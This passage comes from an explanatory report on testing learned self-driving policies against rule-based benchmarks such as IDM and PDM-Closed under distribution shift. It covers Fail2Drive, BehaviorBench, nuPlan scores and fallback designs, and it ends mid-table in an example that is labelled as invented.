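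A new place can also come with a different vehicle and different rules. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in CARLA. They give no comparable crash rate for Tartu, so the size of the change is unknown. The policies could drive in CARLA only if training had varied the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10%. Without this variation, they steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress.

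Sisask and colleagues also watched 110 red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line, which was allowed in training but not in CARLA. These violations mostly reflect a difference in scoring, but a tester who looked only at the total would mistake them for dangerous driving. In the rest, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which is a fault in any city, because the training penalty applied only to crossing the line itself.

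### Other drivers

In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) kept the road the same and changed the traffic. They trained policies by trial and error on a simulated two-lane freeway and, separately, at a merge from a slip road. The surrounding cars followed the IDM formula and a lane-changing rule, with the same settings for every car in the standard traffic and different settings for each car in the randomised traffic. For example, the preferred gap to the car ahead was 1 second in the standard traffic but ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds in the randomised traffic, where many cars also changed lanes much more readily.

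A third kind of traffic came from LimSim, a simulator whose cars plan smooth paths and behave more like real ones. Neither policy in the table below trained in this traffic. Lin and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times and defined success as finishing without a collision, so these success rates are better evidence about crashes than most.

| Road and training traffic | Success, standard traffic | Success, randomised traffic | Success, LimSim traffic |
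|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, standard | 100% | 80.4% | 98.9% |
| Freeway, randomised | 100% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Merge, standard | 98.5% | 56.0% | 95.2% |
| Merge, randomised | 91.6% | 99.3% | 98.2% |

A freeway policy that never crashed in standard traffic failed in almost one run in five when the other drivers were less uniform. The policy with randomised training succeeded in 99.4% of the same tests, but it had trained in that traffic, so the figure doesn't show how it handles unfamiliar traffic. In LimSim traffic, which was new to both policies, randomised training cut failures from 1.1% to 0.1% on the freeway and from 4.8% to 1.8% at the merge.

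The difference was much larger in heavier LimSim traffic. When the rate of cars entering the freeway rose from 0.14 to 0.20 per second, the success rate of the policy with standard training dropped from 98.9% to 66.5%, while that of the policy with randomised training stayed at 99.9%. This shows that the dense traffic was manageable, which a benchmark policy would normally establish. The policy with randomised training drove only about 4% slower, so it didn't avoid crashes by barely moving.

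Randomised training lowered the success rate at the merge in standard traffic from 98.5% to 91.6%. A policy trained on many kinds of driver may do less well with one predictable kind.

Policies trained with recorded human drivers instead of simulated ones can also crash more when the other drivers change. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies entirely among replayed human drivers. Their at-fault collision rate was 0.2% to 0.3% in that traffic, but 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the same policy drove the other vehicles, perhaps because replayed cars never react and the policy had no practice with cars that do.

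### New objects and layouts: paired routes

*Fail2Drive*, a CARLA test from April 2026, uses 100 pairs of routes that average 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair have the same road layout, starting points and traffic, but one contains an ordinary CARLA situation and the other an altered version from one of 17 new scenario classes. Pairing isolates one change at a time and allows more sensitive statistical tests than comparing two unrelated sets of routes.

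Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, who built the test, ran seven learned policies and one rule-based policy on it three times each. A route counts as a success if the vehicle completes it without an infraction.

| Policy | Success, ordinary routes | Success, altered routes | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −7.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −8.7 |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −6.0 |
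| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −14.0 |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −17.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −27.0 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.7 |

The learned policies' success rates fell by an average of 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. The average relative fall, calculated for each policy and then averaged, was 22.8%. The policies that did best on ordinary routes tended to lose the most, but a smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean better performance on the altered routes. Orion lost only 6 points and still succeeded less often on those routes than SimLingo, which lost 24.

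The rule-based expert's performance dropped very little, but it has access to the simulator's true state, including the exact position of every object. The team had also extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, partly to check that the routes could be driven. Its 95.3% therefore shows that nearly all of the altered routes can be solved. It doesn't show that written rules handle unfamiliar conditions better than learned policies do, because the expert's rules already covered these scenarios. The original expert, without the extra rules, would be a fairer benchmark.

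PlanT 2.0 helps to separate the two advantages because it is a learned policy that also receives the true positions of objects. It still had the largest fall of all, so knowing those positions was evidently not enough to prevent one.

### What the altered routes changed

The 17 scenario classes fall into four groups, depending on what the vehicle has to do. For each group, Gerstenecker and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the success rate and Bench2Drive's driving score. This mean is low if either measure is low. The averages below are for the four policies that did best on ordinary routes.

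| Correct response | Example of an altered route | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Do something rarely seen in training | The road is completely blocked, so the car must stop and wait | −53.6% |
| Steer around an obstacle | Roadworks without the usual warning sign | −33.6% |
| Slow down or stop | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| Drive on as normal | Roadworks in the opposite lane | −4.4% |

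Many of the failures suggest that the policies had learned what particular CARLA scenes look like. When the team removed the cones at some roadworks but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ instead failed when the main sign was missing, scoring 0 compared with 33 at ordinary roadworks. Both policies seem to have used one familiar object as the cue to change lanes, and neither reacted properly to the obstruction itself.

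The hardest scenario was a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four policies went from around 100 to 0. A photograph could fool a camera, but TransFuser++ hit the wall even though it also has lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance.

The policies' performance fell less when an unfamiliar situation called for a familiar response. They often braked for deer and zebras, which have long legs and which some policies detected as pedestrians, but they were more likely to ignore pigs and crocodiles. Most policies drove past the roadworks that they should have ignored. The exception was PlanT 2.0, which sometimes swerved around an obstacle that wasn't in its lane.

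Some pairs are better matched than others. In the animal scenario, a pedestrian crosses the ordinary route at the same point, so only the obstacle's appearance is new. The ordinary routes paired with the blocked road, the wall and the group of pedestrians walking in the lane have no obstacle. A familiar obstacle would probably cause part of the fall on these routes too, because an obstructed road is harder than an empty one. All three scenarios belong to the group with the largest fall, so the 53.6% overstates the effect of unfamiliarity alone. Each scenario class also has only about six pairs, so its results are rough.

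Crash rates can't be calculated from the success rates, because a route can fail with or without a crash. SimLingo hit someone in 87% of its runs with pedestrians walking in the lane. Its failures were much milder when stop signs had stickers or snow on them. It stopped too far from the line, and its rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%. A 15-point fall in success could therefore involve a large rise in crashes or a small one.

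The DAgger training described above also raised SimLingo's success rate on these altered routes, from 55% to 66%, even though Zhong and colleagues trained it on standard CARLA routes without any of the new scenarios. Its success rate on the ordinary routes hardly changed (79.3% to 80.0%). The retrained policy slowed down and stopped at blocked roads, which the original SimLingo often drove straight into. Practice with its own mistakes may have taught it to stop more generally when the way ahead isn't clear.

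### How the breadth of training matters

The same test can be familiar to one policy and unfamiliar to another. Cornelisse and colleagues showed how much this matters by training policies on different numbers of scenes, each a real road layout with starting positions and destinations for the road users. The policies learned by self-play, without imitating human driving. Each trained for 20 billion simulated steps, so those with fewer scenes repeated them more often.

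The test used 200 scenes that none of the policies had trained on. The team chose them from 10,000 because the tested vehicle's path crossed the paths of many other road users. The other vehicles followed the IDM formula.

| Training scenes | At-fault collision rate | Rate of all collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
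| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% |

At-fault collisions fell from 42.8% to 3.8%, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first 1,000 scenes. The slight rise between 10,000 and 50,000 scenes is probably noise. Each figure has a published standard error of 0.4 points, but this appears to be calculated as if ten runs of the same scene were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Adding half an hour of human driving as a guide also helped, but less than adding scenes did. It reduced the at-fault rate from 42.8% to 33.1% with 10 training scenes and from 3.8% to 2.8% with 50,000.

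Variety evidently matters more than the amount of practice, which fits the result for randomised traffic. But all the training and test scenes come from one dataset that Waymo recorded in the United States, so a policy trained on 50,000 of them has already encountered many streets similar to those in the test. The experiment shows what happens when training covers more of the conditions a policy will meet. It provides much less evidence about conditions that no amount of this data would cover, such as driving on the left.

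### Can a test stand for shifts that nobody has foreseen?

The average result of a test like *Fail2Drive* depends on which shifts its designers put in. If *wₖ* is the share of test routes with shift *k*, and *dₖ* is the fall in performance that this shift causes, then

average fall = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *wₙdₙ*

The combined score of the four best policies would have fallen by about 4% if the test had included only irrelevant roadworks and similar shifts, and by 54% if it had included only blocked roads and other situations that call for rare behaviour. Neither choice would be wrong, but neither would give an estimate of how the policies would handle unfamiliar conditions on real roads. That estimate would require weighting each shift by how often it occurs and including shifts that nobody has thought of yet.

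Good performance on one kind of shift also doesn't reliably predict good performance on others. On the altered routes, PlanT 2.0 had the best combined score on tasks that required slowing down or stopping, SimLingo on tasks that required steering around something, and TransFuser++ in the other two groups. A buyer who tested only with strange animals would choose PlanT 2.0, but it did worse than TransFuser++ when the road was blocked.

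Test conditions also become less unfamiliar over time. Roundabouts were a shift in CARNOVEL only because the training town had none, and any developer can add them to the training data. *Fail2Drive* forbids training on its scenarios, but it allows policies built on models pretrained on huge collections of internet images. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace what those images contain, and that no amount of testing can fully settle how a policy handles rare situations.

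A poor result is still informative, because a policy that drives into a wall in simulation has a fault even if the wall is unlikely. A good result is more convincing if the developers trained the policy on some kinds of shift and tested it on others. Zhong and colleagues did this in effect when they improved SimLingo without using the new scenarios. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of shift that someone thought of.

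Another approach is for the vehicle to detect unfamiliar conditions as it drives. For each of two methods, Filos and colleagues examined 50 scenes from four seconds before a crash. Disagreement among their networks was a useful warning sign, but the Deep Imitative Model's estimate of how likely its own plan was gave no usable warning. In another version, the vehicle gets help from an expert when disagreement passes a threshold, and its success rate rose as it received more help. The threshold has to be set using existing data, however, so it may not suit a new kind of shift.

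RuleFuser's measure of familiarity, the total number of points that its network adds, can also stay fairly high in scenes where the policy drives noticeably worse. It fell by 66% when a network trained in Boston was tested in Singapore, but by only 21% when one trained in Singapore was tested in Boston. The increases in collisions were closer in size. The Boston policy had 51% more collisions in Singapore than a learned policy trained there, and the Singapore policy had 38% more in Boston than one trained there.

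## The rule-based benchmark policy

Tests built on nuPlan mostly use one of two rule-based policies as the benchmark. The simpler one follows the centre of its lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The other, PDM-Closed, briefly simulates 15 variations of IDM and uses the best one. Neither can change lanes, and a learned policy can look better or worse against them for reasons largely unrelated to its own driving.

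### How the Intelligent Driver Model works

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published IDM in 2000, in a study of traffic congestion. The formula gives a car's acceleration:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*d*/*s*)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ is the speed it would choose on an empty road, *a* is its maximum acceleration and *s* is the gap to the car ahead. The exponent *δ*, usually 4, controls how the acceleration fades as the car approaches *v*₀. The desired gap *d* depends on the situation:

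*d* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *s*₀ is the minimum gap, *T* is the time gap the car tries to keep, Δ*v* is how much faster it is going than the car ahead, and *b* is a comfortable braking rate.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses a desired speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², braking of 2 m/s², a minimum gap of 1 metre and a time gap of 1.5 seconds. Suppose a car with these settings is travelling at 10 m/s, 25 metres behind a car travelling at 5 m/s.

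*d* = 1 + 10 × 1.5 + (10 × 5)/(2√2) = 33.7 m

acceleration = 1 − (10/15)⁴ − (33.7/25)² = 1 − 0.20 − 1.81 = −1.0 m/s²

The car brakes gently because the gap is shorter than the policy's target gap. On an empty road, it would accelerate at 0.8 m/s². If the gap were 20 metres, it would brake at 2.0 m/s², twice as hard as it does here.

IDM sets only the car's speed. In nuPlan, the policy searches the map for a series of lanes to the destination and follows their centre lines. It can slow down for an obstacle but never steers around one.

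The IDM policy's performance depends heavily on its settings. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023), reducing the maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² lowered the policy's nuPlan score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54 out of 100. A description of an IDM benchmark is therefore incomplete without the settings used.

### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

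Dauner and colleagues found that any single desired speed made IDM drive too aggressively in some scenarios and too slowly in others. Their solution, PDM-Closed (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model), considers several speeds and repeats the following steps as the vehicle moves:

1. It chooses a centre line to follow and predicts where everyone else will be over the next eight seconds, assuming that they keep their current speed and direction.
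2. It generates 15 proposals with IDM, using five desired speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) and three positions (on the centre line, 1 metre to its left and 1 metre to its right). Each proposal covers four seconds.
3. It simulates how the vehicle would move if it tried to follow each proposal, using the same controller and vehicle model as nuPlan.
4. It scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort.
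5. It executes the proposal with the highest score. If even that one leads to a predicted collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop instead.

Suppose a parked car sticks out slightly into the lane on a road with a 50 km/h limit. The proposal that follows the centre line at 50 km/h hits the parked car, so it scores badly. A proposal that stays 1 metre to the left may pass safely at the same speed, and PDM-Closed would then choose it. If the parked car blocks the whole lane, all 15 proposals either hit it or stop behind it, and the vehicle waits.

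PDM-Closed predicts that other road users will keep their current speed, so it can't anticipate that a driver will brake at a junction or make room for a merging car. It can react once the driver has done so.

### What makes a benchmark useful

A benchmark policy should get the same score whoever runs it. On Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed scores 92.13 in reactive traffic according to *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) and 92.12 according to *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi. For UrbanDriver, a learned policy, Dauner and colleagues report 50, *TerraZero* 53 and *DriveZero* 64. Some of these figures may come from earlier papers, so they aren't all independent measurements. Still, a learned policy can change each time somebody retrains it, a source of variation that fixed rules avoid.

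A benchmark is also more useful if it wasn't fitted to the training data. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver only in Las Vegas and tested it in four cities. Its closed-loop score in reactive traffic was 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore. The experiment had no rule-based benchmark, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from harder scenarios. An IDM policy would have helped because it isn't trained on data from any city, although its settings may suit some kinds of traffic better than others.

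Simple rules also make failures easier to explain. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) examines the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60.

| Cause of the low score | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in the way | 7 |
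| A simulated IDM car drove dangerously, for example through a red light | 8 |
| A basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| A collision with a pedestrian who was replaying a recording | 6 |
| A collision while merging | 4 |

The first three rows list faults in the test, which account for 28 of the 51 scenarios. The merging collisions are also partly the test's fault, because IDM cars ignore vehicles in the next lane even when the lanes are about to join. A learned policy would probably crash in some of these scenarios too, and anyone who looked only at its crash rate would blame the policy for those crashes.

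### Ways in which the comparison can be unfair

A benchmark policy may have better information than the learned policy. nuPlan avoids this by giving every policy the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map. The benchmark has an advantage when the learned policy drives from camera images, or when the benchmark's designers have written rules for the test scenarios, as with the expert in *Fail2Drive*. This makes a win by the learned policy more convincing, but a loss harder to interpret. On a difficult version of NAVSIM, for example, *DriveZero*'s camera-only policy scored 57.1, while PDM-Closed scored 56.6 with perfect information.

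The benchmark may also suit the test too well. The function that PDM-Closed uses to score its proposals closely resembles nuPlan's own score, so it chooses paths by nearly the same standard that the test applies. Even the number of proposals can favour one test over another. Wu and colleagues cite results for SPDM, a variant of PDM, with two settings:

| Proposals | Score on Val14 | Score on interPlan |
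|---|---|---|
| 15 | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| 60 | 91.60 | 63.66 |

Choosing the number of proposals after seeing the interPlan results could raise the benchmark's score there by more than 21 points, so the settings should be final before anyone runs the shifted tests.

The opposite problem arises when researchers select test scenarios because the benchmark policy did badly in them. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that Test14-hard, another set of nuPlan scenarios, contains the 20 scenarios of each type that were hardest for PDM-Closed. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores 92.8 on Val14 and 65.1 on Test14-hard. Test14-hard is easier for a learned policy with different weaknesses, even if that policy is no better overall. Selecting scenarios by something other than the benchmark policy's results, such as the amount of traffic, would be fairer.

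#### A benchmark that can't change lanes

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan by altering 80 nuPlan scenarios. The vehicle has to deal with roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and parked cars, and has to change lanes in 30 of the scenarios. PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14 but 42 on interPlan.

That 50-point drop came mostly from PDM-Closed getting stuck or staying in the wrong lane, rather than from crashes. In Distelzweig and colleagues' results, its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell only from 97.9 to 91.3, while its score for progress along the route fell from 90 to 45. A learned policy that attempted every lane change could have a higher crash rate than PDM-Closed and still be the better driver.

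Another comparison by Hallgarten and colleagues shows the same problem. The plain IDM policy had a no-collision score of 100%, partly because it never tried to move into the lane it needed. With an added lane-changing rule called MOBIL, it reached that lane 52% of the time, and its no-collision score fell to 80%.

#### Traffic that follows the benchmark's own formula

In nuPlan's reactive tests, IDM controls both the benchmark policy's car and the other cars. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may give their IDM policy an unfair advantage, because the policy and the traffic around it are based on similar assumptions about how vehicles behave.

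Their own results contain only weak evidence that IDM traffic favors the IDM policy. The IDM policy scored 0.73 with replayed traffic and 0.76 with IDM traffic, while UrbanDriver went from 0.68 to 0.67. But replayed cars can't react to anyone, so this comparison mixes the effect of traffic that reacts with the effect of traffic that drives like the IDM policy.

A better check is to replace the IDM cars with other reactive cars, as *nuPlan-R* did with learned traffic. The rule-based policies' scores fell, and learned policies looked better by comparison, especially on Test14-hard. A 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues, cited in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), tested many policies and found that IDM traffic inflates scores and affects rankings.

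These are composite scores, however, so part of the change may be unrelated to safety. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC* argues that some nuPlan measures depend on the recorded human drive and so penalise policies that don't imitate it. The recorded drive becomes harder to follow as the traffic becomes more reactive, so the penalty grows. We need collision figures for several kinds of traffic to find out whether the choice of traffic changes crash rates.

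### BehaviorBench: the same policies in eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues published such figures in May 2026 with a test called BehaviorBench. They made two sets of 1,000 scenes from starting situations in Waymo's recordings of real driving. They drew the routine set, Random1k, at random. For the interactive set, Interactive1k, they chose scenes with features such as crossing paths, near-collisions and many nearby cars.

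The selection formula halves a scene's interactivity score if the vehicle can reach its goal without a lane change or a turn. The interactive set therefore favours scenes that require a turn or a lane change, and PDM can't change lanes. The scenes are still useful, but PDM does poorly in them partly because of how the team chose them.

The main learned policy is called PPO, after the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained it. It learned by self-play, with copies of itself driving the other cars, and its reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The team tested it and PDM in eight kinds of traffic:

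- copies of PPO
- IDM cars
- cars driven by SMART, a model that imitates human drivers
- replayed recordings
- aggressive, normal and cautious cars, all driven by a second self-play policy with adjustable rewards
- a mixture of those three styles

BehaviorBench's composite score for a scene is zero if the vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise, it depends on lane alignment (50%), staying near the centre of the lane (30%) and comfort (20%). PDM had a higher composite score than PPO in all eight kinds of traffic on the routine scenes, but a lower one in all eight on the interactive scenes.

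The crash rates tell a different story. The table below covers the interactive scenes.

| Traffic | At-fault collisions, PDM | At-fault collisions, PPO | Goal reached, PDM | Goal reached, PPO | Composite score, PDM | Composite score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of PPO | 0.9% | 0.5% | 30.6% | 96.9% | 29.1 | 59.5 |
| Aggressive | 0.6% | 0.9% | 35.2% | 96.2% | 34.0 | 58.4 |
| Mixture | 1.1% | 3.1% | 25.4% | 86.8% | 24.6 | 51.5 |
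| Normal | 0.7% | 3.4% | 30.4% | 88.8% | 29.6 | 54.1 |
| IDM | 1.7% | 4.0% | 24.8% | 80.2% | 24.0 | 46.7 |
| SMART | 1.0% | 4.6% | 31.3% | 81.5% | 30.4 | 48.5 |
| Cautious | 1.0% | 5.9% | 17.2% | 76.0% | 16.5 | 44.3 |
| Replayed | 3.1% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 63.7% | 20.6 | 38.8 |

PPO has a higher composite score than PDM in every row because it reaches its goal far more often, but it also causes more collisions in every row except the first. PDM fails to reach the goal in most scenes, so part of its low crash rate comes from driving less.

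Dividing at-fault collisions by the number of goals reached roughly allows for this. In IDM traffic, PPO then has 5.0 collisions per 100 goals and PDM has 6.9, which reverses their order. In replayed traffic, the figures are 33 for PPO and 15 for PDM. The calculation ignores driving in runs where the policy didn't reach the goal, so it can't establish which policy is safer.

The composite score is also misleading on the routine scenes. In IDM traffic, PDM scored 63.7 and PPO scored 58.8, but their at-fault collision rates were almost the same (1.2% and 1.4%), and PPO reached its goal more often (92.2% against 67.7%). PDM scored higher because it drove more smoothly and kept to its lane better.

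#### Why PPO crashes more in unfamiliar traffic

PPO's at-fault collision rate on the interactive scenes is eight times as high in IDM traffic as among copies of itself. The team also measured this gap at several points during training and describes it as an order of magnitude. After 100 billion simulated steps, counting each car's steps separately, PPO rarely hit its own copies, but its collision rate in IDM traffic had not steadily improved.

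Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that PPO had adapted too closely to its training traffic. Alternatively, IDM cars may be unrealistic and cause collisions that human drivers would avoid. SMART traffic helps test this because it behaved most like human drivers on a standard measure of realism (0.74, against 0.67 for IDM and 0.80 for the real recordings). PPO's collision rate was slightly higher in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, which supports the team's conclusion.

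The results in replayed traffic are weaker evidence, because an assertive policy will hit some of the unresponsive cars regardless of how it was trained. But PPO also did badly among cautious cars, which suggests that it relied on other drivers to keep moving, as its copies do. Cornelisse and colleagues' policies, described in the previous section, showed the reverse pattern. They were trained among replayed cars and crashed more among copies of themselves.

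The results don't show that all self-play has this problem. Distelzweig and colleagues credit GigaFlow, an earlier system, with producing robust policies by varying the rewards during training so that the copies drive differently. BehaviorBench also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, which are very important at real junctions.

### Learned policies have overtaken the rules on nuPlan

In 2023, rule-based policies clearly outperformed learned ones in nuPlan's closed-loop tests. On Val14 with reactive traffic, Dauner and colleagues reported scores of 92 for PDM-Closed, 77 for plain IDM and 72 for the best purely learned policy. They also won that year's nuPlan challenge, and many later papers took it as established that rule-based policies do better than learned ones in closed-loop driving.

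The gap had nearly closed by April 2025, when *CaRL* presented a reinforcement learning policy that scored 90.6 in reactive traffic. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues reported a score of 94.2 on Val14 for TerraZero, a policy trained by self-play without human demonstrations. TerraZero also scored 70.9 on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed.

*DriveZero* followed in September 2026. Its driving policy, DriveRL, also learned by reinforcement learning without human demonstrations, and it beat PDM-Closed in all six standard nuPlan settings.

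| Test | Traffic | PDM-Closed | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Replayed | 92.8 | 95.2 |
| Val14 | Reactive (IDM) | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| Test14-random | Replayed | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Test14-random | Reactive (IDM) | 91.6 | 95.0 |
| Test14-hard | Replayed | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| Test14-hard | Reactive (IDM) | 75.2 | 89.2 |

The largest leads are on Test14-hard, where the choice of scenarios counts against PDM-Closed. The others are between 2 and 5 points.

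The learned policies also score better on collisions, but the difference is smaller still. On Val14 with reactive traffic, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions is 97.9 for PDM-Closed, 98.6 for DriveRL and 99.0 for TerraZero. If every collision had involved a vehicle or a person, these scores would correspond to about 23, 16 and 11 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Collisions with objects can lower the score by half as much, so the real numbers may be higher.

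Most of these tests took place in conditions similar to those in training. DriveRL trained on more than 900,000 other scenes from the nuPlan dataset, and half of its simulated training traffic used IDM. The concern about IDM traffic therefore applies to the learned policy as well. *DriveZero* reports that self-play training brought little benefit on nuPlan, and suggests this is because more natural interaction brings no advantage with the benchmark's IDM cars.

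TerraZero's result on interPlan is better evidence that the policy drives well in difficult situations, but the policy's training included roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the interPlan scenarios resemble scenes it had practised. For each test, they also adjusted inputs that influence its driving style, without retraining it, whereas PDM-Closed had no such adjustment.

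A policy can also score high on nuPlan while driving unsafely in ways the score doesn't measure. In a separate *DriveZero* experiment, adding a training penalty for running red lights cut these violations from 3.9% to 2.0%, but the policy's score fell in all six settings. Rule-based policies no longer beat learned ones on nuPlan, but we can't tell from these results which would crash less in a city that neither had encountered.

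### When the benchmark is part of the policy under test

Some policies combine learning with the same rules that serve as the benchmark. Distelzweig and colleagues' PDM+PPO lets PDM drive by default. If all 15 of PDM's proposals score zero, because each one crashes, leaves the road or makes too little progress, PPO takes over. The vehicle then considers PPO's eight most likely actions, simulates each for one second and executes the best. (On nuPlan, where simulation is slower, it simply takes PPO's most likely action.)

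| At-fault collisions, interactive scenes | PDM | PPO | PDM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of PPO | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| IDM traffic | 1.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| SMART traffic | 1.0% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Replayed traffic | 3.1% | 21.2% | 14.6% |

In IDM traffic, the combination of PDM and PPO causes fewer collisions than either policy alone and reaches its goal in 66.7% of scenes, compared with 24.8% for PDM. In SMART and replayed traffic, it causes more collisions than PDM, probably because PPO takes over in difficult moments and then responds wrongly to the other cars.

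A comparison between PDM+PPO and PDM measures only the effect of these handovers. If the simulator gives the same result every time, the two policies drive identically in any run without a handover. So

difference in crash rate = *p* × (*h* − *r*)

where *p* is the share of runs in which PPO takes over at least once, *h* is the combined policy's crash rate in those runs, and *r* is PDM's crash rate in the same runs. Suppose that PPO takes over in 10% of runs, and that the combined policy crashes in 5% of them where PDM would have crashed in 12%. The overall crash rate then falls by only 0.7 percentage points, even though the handovers prevent more than half of the crashes in those runs.

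Other designs let the learned policy drive and use rules as the fallback. The same formula applies if *p* is the share of runs in which the learned policy drives at all. If the rules took over at the start of every run, the combined policy would match the benchmark, however badly the learned policy would have driven. This matters most in unfamiliar conditions, where a good fallback system switches to the rules more often. A small gap between the combined policy and the benchmark could then mean that the learned policy copes well or that it rarely drives.

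In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the fallback policy was also learned. A simulated car on a four-lane highway normally used a fast policy. A network predicted how close the nearest vehicle would soon be, and a running estimate of the network's errors added a safety margin. When the prediction plus the margin passed a threshold, the car switched to a more cautious policy.

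Both policies had trained at 20 to 30 metres per second. The team then raised the top speed to 50, with each run lasting 40 seconds or until the first crash. The fast policy alone lasted 13.3 seconds on average at 36.0 metres per second, and the switching version lasted 34.9 seconds at 25.3. Switching prevented or delayed crashes, largely by keeping the car within the training speeds. The method's mathematical guarantee limits how often the distance predictions miss by more than the margin, not how often the car crashes.

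Sometimes the learned part of a policy doesn't affect the driving. PDM-Hybrid, which Dauner and colleagues developed for the nuPlan challenge, uses a neural network to correct only the part of the planned path beyond the first two seconds. nuPlan's controller uses only those first two seconds before the policy plans again, so PDM-Hybrid has the same closed-loop scores as the rule-based PDM-Closed. The same rules determine the driving in both, so comparing their crash rates wouldn't test a learned policy.

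Researchers who test a combined policy should also run each part alone and report how often each one was in control. Without those figures, a low crash rate can't be credited to the learned part.

### Choosing a benchmark

The benchmark policy should receive the same information as the learned policy. If the learned policy uses cameras, the benchmark can use the output of the same perception system, as in Look's experiments with UniAD. The benchmark's code and settings should be public, and nobody should adjust them after seeing the shifted tests.

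The benchmark policy must also be able to do what the tests require. PDM-Closed is a reasonable choice for following traffic or passing a car that sticks out slightly into the lane. In tests that require lane changes, its crash rate mainly shows what happens when a vehicle doesn't attempt them. Running the benchmark policy in familiar conditions first helps reveal such limitations, because a policy that reaches few of its goals there is unlikely to be a useful reference elsewhere.

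The traffic shouldn't follow only the benchmark's formula or consist only of the learned policy's training partners. If there is time for only one extra test, changing the traffic model is a good choice, because PPO's crash rate on the same scenes ranged from 0.5% to 21.2% depending on which model controlled the other cars.

Using two benchmarks is safer than using one if they have different weaknesses. IDM and PDM are too similar for this to help much. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, their at-fault collision rates differ by at most 0.9 percentage points in every kind of traffic, and neither policy changes lanes. A rule-based policy that can change lanes would be a more useful second benchmark, and so would a fixed learned policy if its developers published the exact trained version.

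SMART can serve as an example, because Distelzweig and colleagues tested it as a driving policy as well as using it for traffic.

| At-fault collisions, interactive scenes | IDM | PDM | SMART | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM traffic | 1.7% | 1.7% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| Replayed traffic | 3.6% | 3.1% | 8.7% | 21.2% |

In IDM traffic, PPO has more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the rule-based policies but less than a third as many as SMART, so it looks either dangerous or fairly safe depending on the benchmark. In replayed traffic, it does worse than all three benchmarks, so that result doesn't depend on which one is used.

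## Comparing a learned policy's crash rate with the benchmark's

Comparing a learned policy with a benchmark policy requires each policy's crash rate in training conditions and in shifted conditions, four rates in all. The figures below are invented. They assume that each rate comes from 1,000 test runs and that both policies drive the same runs.

| Invented example | Training conditions | Shifted conditions |
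|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 1% (10 crashes) | 6% (60 crashes) |
| Benchmark policy | 3% (30 crashes) | 4% (40 crashes) |

The learned policy is the safer of the two in training conditions and the more dangerous one in shifted conditions.

### What each summary measures

People summarise these four numbers in several ways, and each summary answers a different question.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
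|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the policies in training conditions? | 1 − 3 | −2 points |
| How far apart are they in shifted conditions? | 6 − 4 | +2 points |
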